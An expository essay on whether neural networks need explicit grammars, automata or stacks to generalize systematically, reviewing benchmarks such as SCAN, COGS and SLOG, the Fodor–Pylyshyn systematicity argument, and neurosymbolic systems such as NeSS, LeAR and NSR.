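# Do neural networks need explicit grammars or automata to generalize systematically?

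## The question, and the tests used to study it

Systematic generalization means producing the outputs a general rule would give for new combinations of familiar parts. A person who understands "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" will also understand "jump twice" the first time they hear it. Nobody writes such rules into a standard neural network. Instead, a training procedure adjusts its numerical weights until its outputs fit a set of examples. In small controlled experiments from 2018 onwards, standard networks often failed to generalize from "jump" to "jump twice". One common remedy was to add explicit rules by attaching a grammar or some other symbolic device to the network.

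Akyürek, Akyürek and Andreas (2020), in *Learning to Recombine and Resample Data for Compositional Generalization*, asked whether a learner needs explicit rules to generalize in a rule-like way, or can do so "without appeal to an underlying symbolic generative process". They concluded that it often can do without them, and supported this with a method that builds new training examples from pieces of old ones. Weißenhorn and colleagues (2022) gave the opposite answer in their title, *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers*. The debate goes back at least to Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 attack on neural networks as models of the mind.

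Akyürek and colleagues wanted to do without what they called "symbolic scaffolding". The phrase covers any explicit grammar, automaton, stack or set of tree rules that a neural model uses in training or at run time, whether a person supplies it or a program induces it from data. A standard sequence model has no such scaffolding. It maps an input string to an output string using either a recurrent network, which processes a string one word at a time and carries a running state, or a Transformer, in which every word can draw on every other.

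Both sides accept that the training examples alone can't determine how a learner generalizes. Suppose the training data show that "walk" means WALK, "walk twice" means WALK WALK and "jump" means JUMP. One hypothesis is that "twice" repeats whatever comes before it. Another is that "twice" goes with "walk" and that "jump" always stands alone. Both fit the data perfectly. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalization over another when both fit the training data, and every learner has some. The two sides disagree about how strong the bias has to be, and whether it has to take the form of rules that someone could write down.

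### Grammars, automata and stacks

A grammar is a finite set of rules that build strings out of smaller pieces. A synchronous grammar builds an input string and its output together, so that each rule has two halves. Here are four rules for a fragment of SCAN, a miniature command language that Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, designed for experiments of this kind:

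```
V → ⟨ walk ,       WALK  ⟩
V → ⟨ jump ,       JUMP  ⟩
S → ⟨ V twice ,    V V   ⟩
C → ⟨ S₁ and S₂ ,  S₁ S₂ ⟩
```

The derivation of "jump twice" starts from S. The rule for "twice" turns S into the pair ⟨V twice, V V⟩, where both copies of V in the output stand for the same phrase. The rule for "jump" then replaces every V, giving ⟨jump twice, JUMP JUMP⟩. The last rule extends this to "jump twice and walk twice", with the output JUMP JUMP WALK WALK. The strict textbook definition pairs each input symbol with exactly one symbol in the output, so a rule that copies V needs a slightly looser definition.

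The rule for "twice" uses the symbol V, which stands for any verb. When a line for a new verb is added to the grammar, the existing rules cover every longer command with that verb. Grammars are attractive here because systematic generalization follows from the notation.

An automaton is an abstract machine that moves between states as it reads symbols. A finite-state transducer is an automaton with finitely many states that reads one string and writes another. A transducer for "twice" could write JUMP when it reads "jump" and move to a state that stands for "the last verb was jump". If it then reads "twice", it writes JUMP again and returns to the start. This design needs a separate state for each verb and a separate "twice" transition out of each of those states. Someone who built the machine purely from data that lacked "jump twice" would leave that transition out. So even a symbolic machine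 like this needs some principle for sharing transitions between verbs if it is to generalize systematically.

SCAN has no recursion, which means that no phrase can contain another phrase of its own kind, and its grammar yields exactly 20,910 commands. A transducer with enough states could cover them all. English, which has recursion, is harder. *SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) uses sentences with center embedding, where one clause sits in the middle of another, as in "the mouse that the cat that the dog chased held". The verbs come in the reverse order of their subjects, so "chased" goes with "dog" and "held" goes with "cat". A program can match them with a stack, a store from which the last item in comes out first. It adds "cat" and then "dog", removes "dog" when it reaches "chased", and removes "cat" when it reaches "held".

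A machine with a fixed number of states can do the same for one or two levels, with a state for each possible list of waiting nouns. Past some depth it runs out of states. Two different lists then lead to the same state, so the machine must treat them alike and gets at least one wrong. A simplified mathematical version is the language aⁿbⁿ, some number of a's followed by equally many b's, which no finite automaton can recognize for every n. Recurrent networks can model that language accurately, as Akyürek and colleagues point out, and they don't need a built-in stack to do so. But aⁿbⁿ requires only a counter, which wouldn't be enough to match each noun with its own verb.

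### SCAN

A SCAN command uses up to nine words from a vocabulary of 13, and its output is a sequence drawn from six actions. Besides "twice" and "and", the language has "thrice", "after" (which reverses the order of two phrases), "opposite" and "around". For example, "jump around right" means RTURN JUMP four times. The usual score is exact-match accuracy, the share of test items whose whole output is correct, so an output with one wrong action in forty counts as a failure.

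SCAN tests systematic generalization through its splits, the ways experimenters divide the commands between training and testing. Lake and Baroni devised most of the splits in the table below. *Rearranging the Familiar* (Loula, Baroni and Lake, 2018) introduced the around-right split.

| Split | Training set | Test set | Recurrent networks, 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 80% of commands | the other 20% | 99.8% |
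| jump | "jump" alone, and every command without it | all longer commands with "jump" | 1.2%, later 12.5% |
| around-right | every command except those that combine "around" with "right" | commands with "around right" | 2.5% |
| length | commands that take up to 22 actions | commands that take 24 to 48 | 20.8% |

These are old results on small networks, and they matter now mainly as the starting point for later work. Lake and Baroni tried 180 network configurations, each with five random initializations, and the first figures for the random, jump and length splits are averages for the best configuration on each split. The later jump figure and the around-right figure come from Baroni's 2019 review, *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, which included better-tuned models.

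Lake and Baroni also held out "turn left" in place of "jump", and the best network scored 90.3%, which complicates the reading of the jump result as a plain absence of rules. The network did better on "turn left" because the action LTURN appears throughout the training outputs, for commands such as "walk left", while JUMP appears only as the output of "jump". They also compared the vectors that a network had formed for each command. "Run" and "look" had a similarity of 0.73, where 1 means identical direction, but "jump" and "run" had a similarity of only 0.15. The network had not learned to represent "jump" like the other verbs, so nothing it had learned about them carried over to "jump".

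Adding a few longer "jump" commands to the training set raised accuracy considerably. With 8 different ones, accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands was 38.3%, and with 32 it was 88.4%. Lake and Baroni read this as evidence against rules, since a learner that used rules would not need the extra examples. The result is equally an early sign that the contents of the training set matter a lot.

A learner that has seen "jump" only on its own could reasonably conclude that it's a different kind of word, which is a fair objection to the jump split. The around-right split addresses this objection, because "right" and "left" otherwise behave identically in the training data and "around left" appears many times. Recurrent networks did even worse on it. Dessì and Baroni (2019), in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, then tested a convolutional network, which processes a string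 through sliding windows and has no running state. Baroni reports scores of 69.2% on jump and 56.7% on around-right. A missing rule would not explain the pattern of errors, since the network could execute "run around right" but not "walk around right".

### COGS, SLOG and two others

SCAN's commands are far from ordinary English. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) comes closer, with 24,155 training examples that pair English sentences with logical forms, which are formulas that state who did what. "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁), which means that there is a cat x₁ and a smiling event x₂ whose agent is x₁. The test set has 21 categories of 1,000 sentences each, and every category requires a combination that is missing from the training set.

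Eighteen of those categories test lexical generalization, which is using a known word in a position where it did not appear in training. For example, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject in training ("A hedgehog ate the cake") and as an object in testing ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). Weißenhorn and colleagues describe this as learning to fill fixed templates. The other three categories test structural generalization, which is using a known phrase structure in a position or combination that did not appear in training. For example, phrases like "the cake on the plate" are always objects in training, but in testing such a phrase is a subject ("The cake on the table burned"), so the template itself is new.

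Kim and Linzen trained a Transformer and two versions of the LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it retains. All three scored between 96% and 99% on new sentences of familiar kinds. On the generalization set, the Transformer averaged 35%, the one-directional LSTM 32%, and the two-directional LSTM 16%, though scores varied widely between runs that differed only in random seed. Almost all the successes were in the lexical categories, and structural accuracy was at or near zero. Making the Transformer five times larger didn't help. Giving each new word 100 training examples instead of one did help, but this applied only to the lexical categories.

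COGS has so many lexical categories that a model can get a good overall score and still fail on structure. Li and colleagues built SLOG to keep such failures from being hidden. It has 17 structural categories, three of them from COGS, each with 1,000 test sentences, as in COGS. They include relative clauses in new positions, new kinds of question, and nesting at new depths. For training, Li and colleagues added newly generated sentences to the COGS data, bringing the total to 32,755 examples. They also scored answers slightly more leniently, ignoring the order of the conjuncts and the names of the variables. Even so, no Transformer they tried in 2023 scored above 40.6%, including models with extensive pretraining on ordinary text.

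Length and depth generalization means handling inputs or outputs that are longer or more deeply nested than any in training. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) calls this productivity and tests it separately from the recombination of known parts. The separation is useful because a network may have the right rule for combining phrases and still fail at output position 300 if it never had to write that far in training. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network on SCAN's length split to stop at the correct length, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. Stopping at the wrong point therefore explained part of the failure, but about 40% of the network's outputs were still wrong.

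Deeper sentences are usually longer too, so the COGS depth categories confound depth with length. To separate the two, Li and colleagues sorted deeply nested test sentences by the length of the correct output. Every Transformer scored zero when that output was longer than 229 tokens, the longest in training. Depth was still difficult below that length, where T5, a pretrained Transformer, scored 37.0% on stacked prepositional phrases ("the cat in the box on the mat…"), 17.7% on stacked clauses and 0% on center embedding.

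Researchers also often use two other datasets, CFQ and GeoQuery. CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions) pairs synthetic questions with database queries. Its training and test sets contain individual elements at about equal frequencies but combine them very differently. GeoQuery is a much smaller and older collection of questions that people wrote about United States geography, each paired with a formal query. Researchers often re-split it so that the test queries follow patterns absent from training.

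People wrote GeoQuery's questions, but grammars or similar rule systems generated the other four datasets. SLOG used a synchronous grammar much like the fragment above. Because the data follows these rules, a system that recovers them will score close to 100%. These four tests therefore favor grammars, and success on them is weaker evidence that a system can handle ordinary language, where rules have exceptions. Researchers also dispute whether some of the splits give a learner enough evidence to find the intended rule.

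### Where the structure can sit

The systems people have built can have structure in any of four places, ranging from the heaviest commitment to the lightest, so asking only whether a network needs a grammar is too coarse.

An explicit grammar can be a component that runs at test time. In *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026), a network assigns a grammatical type to each content word, then a fixed parser with no learned parts assembles the sentence and derives its logical form. This system reaches 90.7% on SLOG. The system in *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* (2020) induces a grammar for SCAN from examples, rather than relying on one written by a person, and then applies it.

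An explicit grammar can be used only during training. An experimenter uses a synchronous grammar to generate extra examples, trains a standard sequence model on the enlarged set, and then discards the grammar. The model has no symbolic component to consult at test time, although the grammar helped train it.

A network's architecture can mildly favor certain generalizations, making them easier to learn without stating any rule. In a crude example, Dessì and Baroni swapped one off-the-shelf network for another, kept the training data the same, and saw accuracy on the jump split rise from 12.5% to 69.2%.

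It can also be in the data alone. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, argue that Transformers fail on new structures largely because the standard training sets vary so little. Their measure, type diversity, is the number of different structures that phrases of one category have in the training data. "A cat" and "the mice" count as one noun phrase structure, and "a cat on a mat" as a second.

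Evidence bears more strongly on some of these four than on others. A single clean success by a plain network trained on better data is enough to show that the task didn't need a grammar. A failure shows much less, because another weak preference or another dataset might have worked. How to classify recombination, which means making new training examples from pieces of existing ones, depends on what does the recombining. A grammar that does it is a training tool, but when a neural network learns to do it from the same examples, as in the work of Akyürek and colleagues, no grammar is involved at any stage. The network still gets built-in help from a mechanism that makes copying fragments easy, and from hand-designed rules of thumb for choosing which examples to combine and for keeping only the new ones that contain rare words or tags.

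## The case for putting a grammar or a stack inside the model

The best-known argument for putting symbolic structure into a model of the mind dates from 1988, when neural networks were newly popular as theories of human thought, under the name connectionism. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted connectionism with what they called Classical theories, in which the representation of a complex thought contains representations of its parts, and mental processes respond to that structure.

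They illustrate the difference with two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first is a network in which activity in a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". The second writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears there, it writes P. The expression "A&B" on the tape physically contains "A", but the node labelled "A&B" contains no other node, and the network would run the same without its label. The tape machine's rule covers any expression of that form, such as "C&D", while the network needs new wiring for each case.

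A Classical system, in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, must have constituent structure, which means phrases that have other phrases as parts. They say that the dispute isn't about explicit rules, since a Classical system can have its rules built into the way it works, with no stored copy. Their argument therefore favors stacks and trees inside a model more directly than it favors a written grammar.

The argument has four premises:

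1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. A theory of the mind has to explain why this is so, and can't leave it as a lucky accident.
3. If mental processes operate on representations built out of parts, systematicity follows.
4. A network either lacks such representations, which leaves systematicity unexplained, or has them, which makes it a Classical system that happens to run on a network.

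If all four hold, neural networks may describe how a brain runs a Classical mind, but they are no alternative to one.

### Is thought systematic, and what would explain it?

Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast knowing a language with memorizing an enormous phrase book. Someone with only the phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. A native speaker who can say one can always say the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the claim to animals, and bet that any animal that can learn to choose the picture where the square is larger than the triangle can also learn the reverse. They also apply it to inference, since nobody can infer P from "P and Q and R" without being able to infer it from "P and Q". The phrase book is a fair picture of vocabulary, however, because learning what "cat" refers to doesn't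 help with "deciduous conifer".

Fodor and Pylyshyn base their argument on systematicity because a connectionist can reasonably deny the stronger claim that people can understand unboundedly many sentences. People get lost in center-embedded sentences only a few levels deep. It is much harder to deny that someone who understands "John loves the girl" will understand "the girl loves John".

Critics answered that people are less systematic than this argument claims. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves say it is uncertain exactly how systematic natural languages are, and they accept that idioms such as "kick the bucket" are exceptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry, Kent Johnson argued in 2004 that careful definitions of systematicity are either trivial or false. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural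 networks?*, add experimental evidence that people use rules of thumb that depart from the symbolic ideal, and that their knowledge of the world interferes with their judgments of logical validity. By contrast, McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, assumes that thought is systematic and restates the challenge to connectionists. I think the critics' objection weakens the premise but doesn't refute it, because people have far fewer gaps in their language than they would if they had only memorized a phrase book.

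Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that connectionists can't explain the systematicity of thought just by stipulating it, for example by deciding to build only networks in which a node for "John loves the girl" comes with a node for "the girl loves John". They say some mechanism has to enforce systematicity, and the only one they knew of was Classical architecture. In 1990, Fodor and McLaughlin set a stricter requirement, that the explanation must show why systematicity holds as a matter of natural law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that Classical theories can't meet this requirement either.

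The reason lies in the third premise, that constituent structure guarantees systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn's own example is a grammar in which a sentence consists of a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, whoever has this grammar gets both sentences at once. But a different grammar is just as Classical:

```
S  → NP loves NP           S     → Lover loves Loved
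NP → John                  Lover → John
NP → the girl              Loved → the girl
```

The grammar on the left yields four sentences. The one on the right yields only "John loves the girl", even though it also builds that sentence from parts by rule. Aizawa, Matthews and Hadley all pointed out in 1997 that a Classical system is systematic only if it has the right rules, and that being Classical doesn't ensure this. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence that children never go through a stage of treating subjects and objects as different kinds of phrase. But that is evidence about which grammar children have, and merely having a grammar wouldn't ensure that they treat subjects and objects as the same kind of phrase.

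This objection is the most damaging for anyone who wants to build a systematic machine. Constituent structure makes generalization possible, but the learner still needs some source for the categories that group "John" with "the girl".

### Can a network have constituents of its own?

The fourth premise offers connectionists a choice between no constituents and Classical ones. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that researchers had already built structured representations into networks many times, so structure couldn't be what divided the two camps. The best-known attempt is Paul Smolensky's tensor product. It assigns a vector to each word and to each role a word can play, multiplies every word by its role, and adds up the results. Here is a toy version that leaves out the verb:

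```
John     = (1, 2)         subject = (0.6,  0.8)
the girl = (3, 1)         object  = (0.8, −0.6)

"John loves the girl"     "the girl loves John"
   3    −1                   2.6    1.8
   2     1                   2.2   −0.4
```

Each sentence becomes a grid of four numbers. No single number stands for John, but multiplying the left-hand grid by the subject vector gives (1, 2), the vector for John, and multiplying it by the object vector gives (3, 1), the vector for the girl. Any word can combine with any role, so a network that can represent one of the sentences can represent the other. David Chalmers found in 1990 that a network can process such representations correctly without first extracting the parts.

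Whether these count as constituents depends on the definition. Under Tim van Gelder's widely used test, a representation is sentence-like only if producing it also produces its parts, as writing "John loves Mary" produces "John". The grids fail that test, but a defender of the Classical view could drop it and accept the tensor product as a new kind of Classical system, since its operations respond to structure. Fodor and McLaughlin argued instead that a network can learn to handle "John loves Mary" and fail on "Mary loves John", so any systematicity it has is still luck. The tensor product guarantees that both representations are available, but not that the rest of the network will treat them alike.

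Chalmers published a more general objection in 1993. If networks can't be systematic because nothing in their wiring guarantees it, then a network that implements a Classical system can't be systematic either, and nor can the brain, since it is a network. Fodor and Pylyshyn can reply that when a network implements a Classical system, the guarantee comes from that system. This reply works only if the Classical system does guarantee systematicity, which brings back the problem of the two grammars.

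Experiments at the time did little to settle the question. In *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), Niklasson and van Gelder list many networks that were said to meet the challenge, but note that it was generally unclear whether they did. Robert Hadley proposed a stricter standard the same year. He required a strongly systematic network to accept "Mary loves John" even if "Mary" never appeared as a subject in training. COGS later tested nearly the same ability with "hedgehog". The 2016 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia entry concluded that no network had yet learned complex semantic processing that generalized to a full range of new inputs.

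### The 2025 reply

Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred from behavior that the mind uses symbols. Large language models now show much of the same behavior without built-in symbolic machinery, so Griffiths and colleagues think we can no longer use that behavior to tell whether a system has such machinery.

Griffiths and colleagues propose using David Marr's levels of analysis to give symbols and neural networks different roles. In Marr's example of bird flight, aerodynamics explains why birds can fly at all, while feathers and muscles explain how they do it. For the mind, the computational level describes the problem and its ideal solution, and the algorithmic level describes the representations and processes that approximate that solution. The proposal keeps symbols at the computational level. In the group's view, grammar and logic describe well enough what people are doing, but something closer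 to a neural network describes how they do it.

This is less of a compromise than it sounds, because Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about representations and the processes that operate on them, which is Marr's algorithmic level. At that level, Griffiths and colleagues favor neural networks. They also allow that Fodor and Pylyshyn could still be right, since research on the insides of trained networks might show that the networks implement symbolic systems.

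The reply also doesn't fully explain how networks come to generalize systematically. Griffiths and colleagues accept that new architectures alone didn't solve the problem, and that networks trained from scratch on perfectly systematic data have often failed to do so. They suggest that the solution is the right kind of training, either at very large scale or through meta-learning, in which a network practices on many small learning problems. All the successful networks learned from data generated by symbolic systems, which Griffiths and colleagues take to include natural language, computer code and mathematics. They also say that a gap remains between networks and people, citing language models that respond unsafely to a dangerous request when its capitalization or spelling is changed.

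### NeSS, a network that operates a stack

The engineering case for symbolic structure doesn't depend on how people think. Every SCAN command has one right answer, which a few rules determine, so a machine that builds phrases out of phrases ought to do well. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines*, built such a system and called it NeSS. Its neural network doesn't write the output sequence directly. It produces an execution trace, which is a sequence of instructions, and a symbolic machine carries them out using a stack and a separate memory. The stack consists of frames, each of which holds a list of items. There are seven instructions:

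| Operation | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| SHIFT | moves the next input word into the top frame |
| REDUCE | replaces the contents of the top frame with output symbols that the network supplies |
| PUSH | puts a new frame on top of the stack |
| POP | removes the top frame and adds its contents to the frame below |
| CONCAT_M | joins selected items from the top frame and the memory, and stores the result in the memory |
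| CONCAT_S | does the same, but puts the result in the top frame |
| FINAL | stops and returns the top frame as the output |

The command "jump around right" means RTURN JUMP four times. Partway through, the top frame holds JUMP and the word "around", and the memory holds RTURN. The network issues CONCAT_M with the arguments 2 and 0. These are positions, counted from zero through the frame and then the memory, so 2 refers to RTURN and 0 to JUMP. The machine joins them in that order and replaces the RTURN in memory with RTURN JUMP. A CONCAT_S can then copy this four times. PUSH and POP let the machine set a half-finished phrase aside, work out the next phrase separately and combine the two afterwards.

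The network bases each instruction on the next word, the memory and the top two frames. It needs the second frame to decide which operation comes first. In arithmetic, if the top frame holds y and the next symbol is a multiplication sign, the network should continue if the frame below has a plus sign, but should POP if that frame has another multiplication sign. The network receives no input from further down the stack, so its input for a long command is much like its input for a short one.

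The machine doesn't force the network to build outputs from parts. The network could SHIFT the whole command into one frame and then issue a single REDUCE that writes the entire output. Chen and colleagues call this a degenerate trace, and it makes NeSS work like an ordinary sequence model. They count this option as an advantage, because it lets NeSS express anything that a sequence model can. But training has to steer the network towards the traces that do build outputs from parts.

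The training data contain only commands and outputs, so NeSS has to find the traces itself. For each example, it samples instructions according to the network's current probabilities, for up to 256 steps. Whenever it produces a sequence that doesn't occur in the correct output, it backs up and tries something else. On SCAN, a REDUCE may write at most two symbols during the search, which rules out most degenerate traces. If the search finds nothing better, NeSS trains on the degenerate trace.

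An incorrect trace can also produce the right answer. "Walk after jump" means JUMP WALK, but the network could translate "walk" as JUMP and "jump" as WALK, join them in the wrong order, and still output JUMP WALK. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues sorted the training set into six lessons. The first four contain examples whose command or output has length one, two, three and four respectively, the fifth has longer commands with at most eight actions, and the sixth has everything else. NeSS extracts rules from what it learned in each lesson, such as translating "jump" as JUMP, and tries those rules first in later searches.

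### Why the categories matter

The last component sorts words into categories. Chen and colleagues call two words operationally equivalent if swapping one for the other never changes which operations the machine should perform. "Walk twice" and "jump twice" need the same operations and differ only in what REDUCE writes. When two training examples have the same sequence of operations, NeSS pairs their words by position and trains the network to put both words of each pair in the same category. The network then chooses operations based on the next word's category instead of the word itself. On SCAN, it learned to put "left" and "right" in one category, "twice" and "thrice" in another, and "and" and "after" in a third.

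"Jump around right thrice" shows what this achieves. The correct reading works out "jump around right" first, which takes eight actions, and does it three times, for a total of 24. A learner could also apply "thrice" to "right" first:

```
(jump around right) thrice    RTURN JUMP ×4, all of it ×3       24 actions
jump around (right thrice)    RTURN RTURN RTURN JUMP, ×4        16 actions
```

Both readings fit the training data for the length split. Training outputs stop at 22 actions, which excludes the correct 24-action output for "jump around right thrice" and for the same command with "walk", "run" or "look". "Turn around right thrice" is short enough to include, but it produces twelve right turns on either reading. The training set does contain "jump around right twice", whose 16 actions show that "twice" applies to the whole phrase. If "thrice" belongs to the same category as "twice",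 the network will handle it the same way.

With its category predictors, NeSS scored 100% on the random, jump, around-right and length splits in all five runs. When Chen and colleagues removed the predictors, it still reached 100% in two runs but fell to about 20% in the other three, mainly because of "thrice". As in the problem of the two grammars, a stack and operations for combining phrases were not enough, and the model also needed a way to group words into categories. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's terms, the two successful runs were systematic by accident, because the architecture did not guarantee that result.

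A stack on its own helped even less. Chen and colleagues compared NeSS with an LSTM that has a differentiable stack, which adds and removes items in fractional amounts so that ordinary gradual training can adjust the process. The stack LSTM scored 17.0% on the length split, 0.3% on around-right and 0% on jump, while a recurrent network with no stack scored 13.8% on length and 0.08% on jump. NeSS differs from the stack LSTM in several ways, including its discrete operations, its trace search and its lessons, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them made the difference. Chen and colleagues tested only the categories separately.

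NeSS also did well beyond SCAN. It scored 100% in five runs on a task that requires learning four invented words and three rules from 14 examples, while a standard sequence model scored 2.5%. People averaged 84.3%, so a perfect score may be the right target for a command interpreter but not for a theory of human thought. When parsing a small programming language, NeSS made no errors on inputs of 5,000 symbols after training on inputs of about ten. The stack LSTM learned the training examples perfectly but got every test input wrong.

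### Two systems that learn more of the structure

NeSS has to discover a sequence of instructions, and the tree behind a sentence is only implicit in it. LeAR, short for Learning Algebraic Recombination, looks for the tree directly. Liu, An and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Algebraic Recombination for Compositional Generalization*, start from a definition of compositionality that goes back to Richard Montague. If m gives the meaning of an expression, then for every grammatical operation f there must be an operation g on meanings such that

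m(f(e₁, …, eₖ)) = g(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ)).

When meaning is compositional, combining expressions and then interpreting the result gives the same meaning as interpreting each expression and then combining their meanings. The system has to learn how sentences break up into phrases and, for each way of combining phrases, how to combine their meanings.

In LeAR, a component called the Composer scores every pair of neighboring words, merges the best pair into one node, and repeats this until a single tree covers the sentence. It can also replace a node's contents with one of two or three abstract category symbols, so that processing further up the tree can't depend on the details inside the phrase. The Interpreter then assigns a meaning or an operation to each node that has a category. For the database queries in CFQ, there are two operations for combining meanings, one that conjoins two conditions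 and one that links a relation to its argument. LeAR is trained without being given the correct trees. It builds a candidate tree, computes the resulting meaning, and receives a reward based on how much of that meaning overlaps with the right answer.

LeAR reached 90.9% on CFQ, compared with 67.3% for the best earlier system and about 42% at best for a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters. On COGS it reached 97.7%, compared with 35% for Kim and Linzen's Transformer. Even if all of LeAR's errors on COGS fell in the three structural categories, its accuracy there would still be about 84%, so it did not fail on structure. Later work on COGS compares systems like LeAR with others, such as the grammar-based AM-Parser.

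Liu and colleagues also removed components one at a time, which helps separate what LeAR learned from what they gave it. Without the category symbols, accuracy on CFQ dropped only to 85.4%. When they replaced the network that builds the tree with one that represents each phrase by its first and last words, accuracy dropped to 30.4%. The system still had the same hand-defined operations, so these weren't enough to solve CFQ without a good way of finding phrases. The same change reduced accuracy much less on COGS, to 80.7%.

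The Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine, or NSR, learns the operations as well. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine for Systematic Generalization*, gave it three modules. The first turns the input, which can be words or images of handwriting, into symbols. The second, a parser, arranges the symbols in a dependency tree. For each symbol, the third searches for a short program that captures its meaning. The programs are built from general-purpose pieces such as zero, "add one", "equals", "if" and recursion. For the handwritten sum 2 + 3 × 9, the parser has to place the multiplication below the addition, so that the programs compute 3 × 9 = 27 and then 2 + 27 = 29.

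During training, NSR first predicts the symbols, the tree and the programs, and computes an answer from them. If the answer is wrong, it searches nearby alternatives, changing a symbol, a dependency or a program, until the answer is right or it runs out of steps. It then trains each module on the repaired version as if it were the correct analysis. Unlike NeSS, it has no special curriculum and no separate procedure for finding categories. Even so, when Li and colleagues looked at which words it treated alike on SCAN's length split, the verbs had formed a group, as had "and" and "after".

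NSR scored 100% on all the SCAN splits. It also scored 100% on PCFG, a set of nested string-editing commands from Hupkes and colleagues' *Compositionality decomposed*, both for unseen combinations of functions and for commands with at least nine functions after training on no more than eight. When Li and colleagues adapted the NeSS code to PCFG, it scored near 0%. They say this is because its stack operations can't express PCFG's two-argument functions, and because its trace search fails with such a large vocabulary and long sequences.

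The zero shows how poorly NeSS transfers in practice, but it isn't evidence against stacks in general. NeSS also scored near 0% on a random split of PCFG, which requires no systematic generalization and on which an ordinary sequence model reached 79%. In principle the degenerate trace should have let NeSS do about as well, so either training broke down or the adapted code wasn't a good fit. NSR's perfect score doesn't show that PCFG requires symbols either, since Transformers with small architectural changes had already reached 96% on the unseen combinations and 85% on the longer commands.

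### How much was built for the test?

| System | What people supplied | What it learned from examples |
|---|---|---|
| NeSS | seven operations, a limit on REDUCE, lessons for each task, a procedure for finding categories | traces, word meanings, word categories |
| LeAR | the possible meanings and operations for each dataset, the number of phrase categories | a tree for each sentence, a meaning or operation for each node |
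| NSR | a standard type of parser, general programming pieces | symbols, dependencies, a program for each symbol |

The people who build these systems have made similar complaints that one another's systems rely too much on knowledge of the task. Chen and colleagues point out that the grammar-inducing system in *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* trained only on grammars in roughly SCAN's format, with four to nine rules for single words and three to seven for combining them. Liu and colleagues describe NeSS as highly specific to SCAN, though they don't include it in their own comparisons. Li and colleagues say that NeSS depends on extensive domain knowledge.

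The complaint that NeSS is tailored to SCAN is partly fair. Chen and colleagues didn't design its seven operations for SCAN alone, since the same ones worked for translation and parsing. But SCAN outputs consist entirely of shorter outputs joined together and repeated, which is exactly what the two CONCAT operations do. Once the network has found the right traces and categories, there is little left for it to get wrong. In LeAR, the task-specific part is the set of operations that experts have to define for each kind of meaning representation. Liu and colleagues consider this manageable but acknowledge that it takes some effort. NSR has the best claim to generality, because its pieces aren't tied to any one task. Li and colleagues prove that four of them suffice to reproduce any finite dataset by looking up each answer in a list. Such a list doesn't generalize, so NSR's success depends on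 its modular design and on the search finding better programs.

All three systems do best when fixed rules give each input a single meaning. Chen and colleagues chose synthetic tests because, they argued, ordinary language datasets mostly measure how well a model handles noise and ambiguity. Their translation task, which asks for new French sentences with the invented word "daxy", still contains some ambiguity, because "you are" has two common translations. NeSS scored 100% when either counted as correct, but three of its five runs scored 62.5% when only one reference translation was allowed. NSR's programs always return the same value for the same input, so, as Li and colleagues note, they can't represent a sentence that has several good translations. LeAR is built on the assumption that each piece of a meaning matches some stretch of the sentence. Liu and colleagues give "Obama's brother"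 as an exception, because the one word "brother" means both "sibling" and "male".

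## Grammars and automata used only to shape training

NeSS, LeAR and NSR use their symbolic parts at test time, so those parts must be able to handle every input. Another approach uses a grammar or an automaton only during training, to shape a standard sequence model. The aim is for the network to learn the rules and still handle inputs that the rules don't cover.

### Recombining examples with a small grammar

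Jia and Liang (2016), in *Data Recombination for Neural Semantic Parsing*, worked out the basic method two years before SCAN appeared. Semantic parsing means translating a sentence into a formal representation such as a database query. Suppose that the GeoQuery training data contain "what states border texas?" and "what is the highest mountain in ohio?", each with its query. A program finds "texas" in both the first question and its query, where it is marked as a state. It replaces both occurrences with a category symbol, does the same for "ohio", and gets a synchronous grammar that includes these rules:

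```
ROOT    → ⟨ what states border STATEID ? ,  answer(… stateid(STATEID) …) ⟩
STATEID → ⟨ texas , texas ⟩
STATEID → ⟨ ohio ,  ohio  ⟩
```

The grammar now yields "what states border ohio?" with the correct query. A second strategy substitutes whole phrases. "States border texas" refers to a set of states, so it can fill the gap in "what is the highest mountain in …?" The resulting question is poor English, but its query is correct. A third strategy joins two or three unrelated examples end to end.

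When a grammar does the parsing, it fails on any question it doesn't cover. Jia and Liang's grammar only has to generate correct training examples, because a recurrent network does the parsing. They trained the network on roughly equal numbers of real and generated examples. Accuracy rose from 85.0% to 89.3% on GeoQuery, from 76.3% to 83.3% on ATIS (questions about flights), and from 75.8% to 77.5% on Overnight, which covers eight small domains such as recipes and calendars.

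Some of this gain does not come from grammar. On ATIS, swapping names brought accuracy to 79.9%, and also joining examples in threes brought it to 83.3%, even though joining unrelated examples does not show how phrases combine. Harder training examples seem to help in their own right. In a separate experiment on artificial data, Jia and Liang found that adding long examples helped more than adding short ones, even though all the test items were short.

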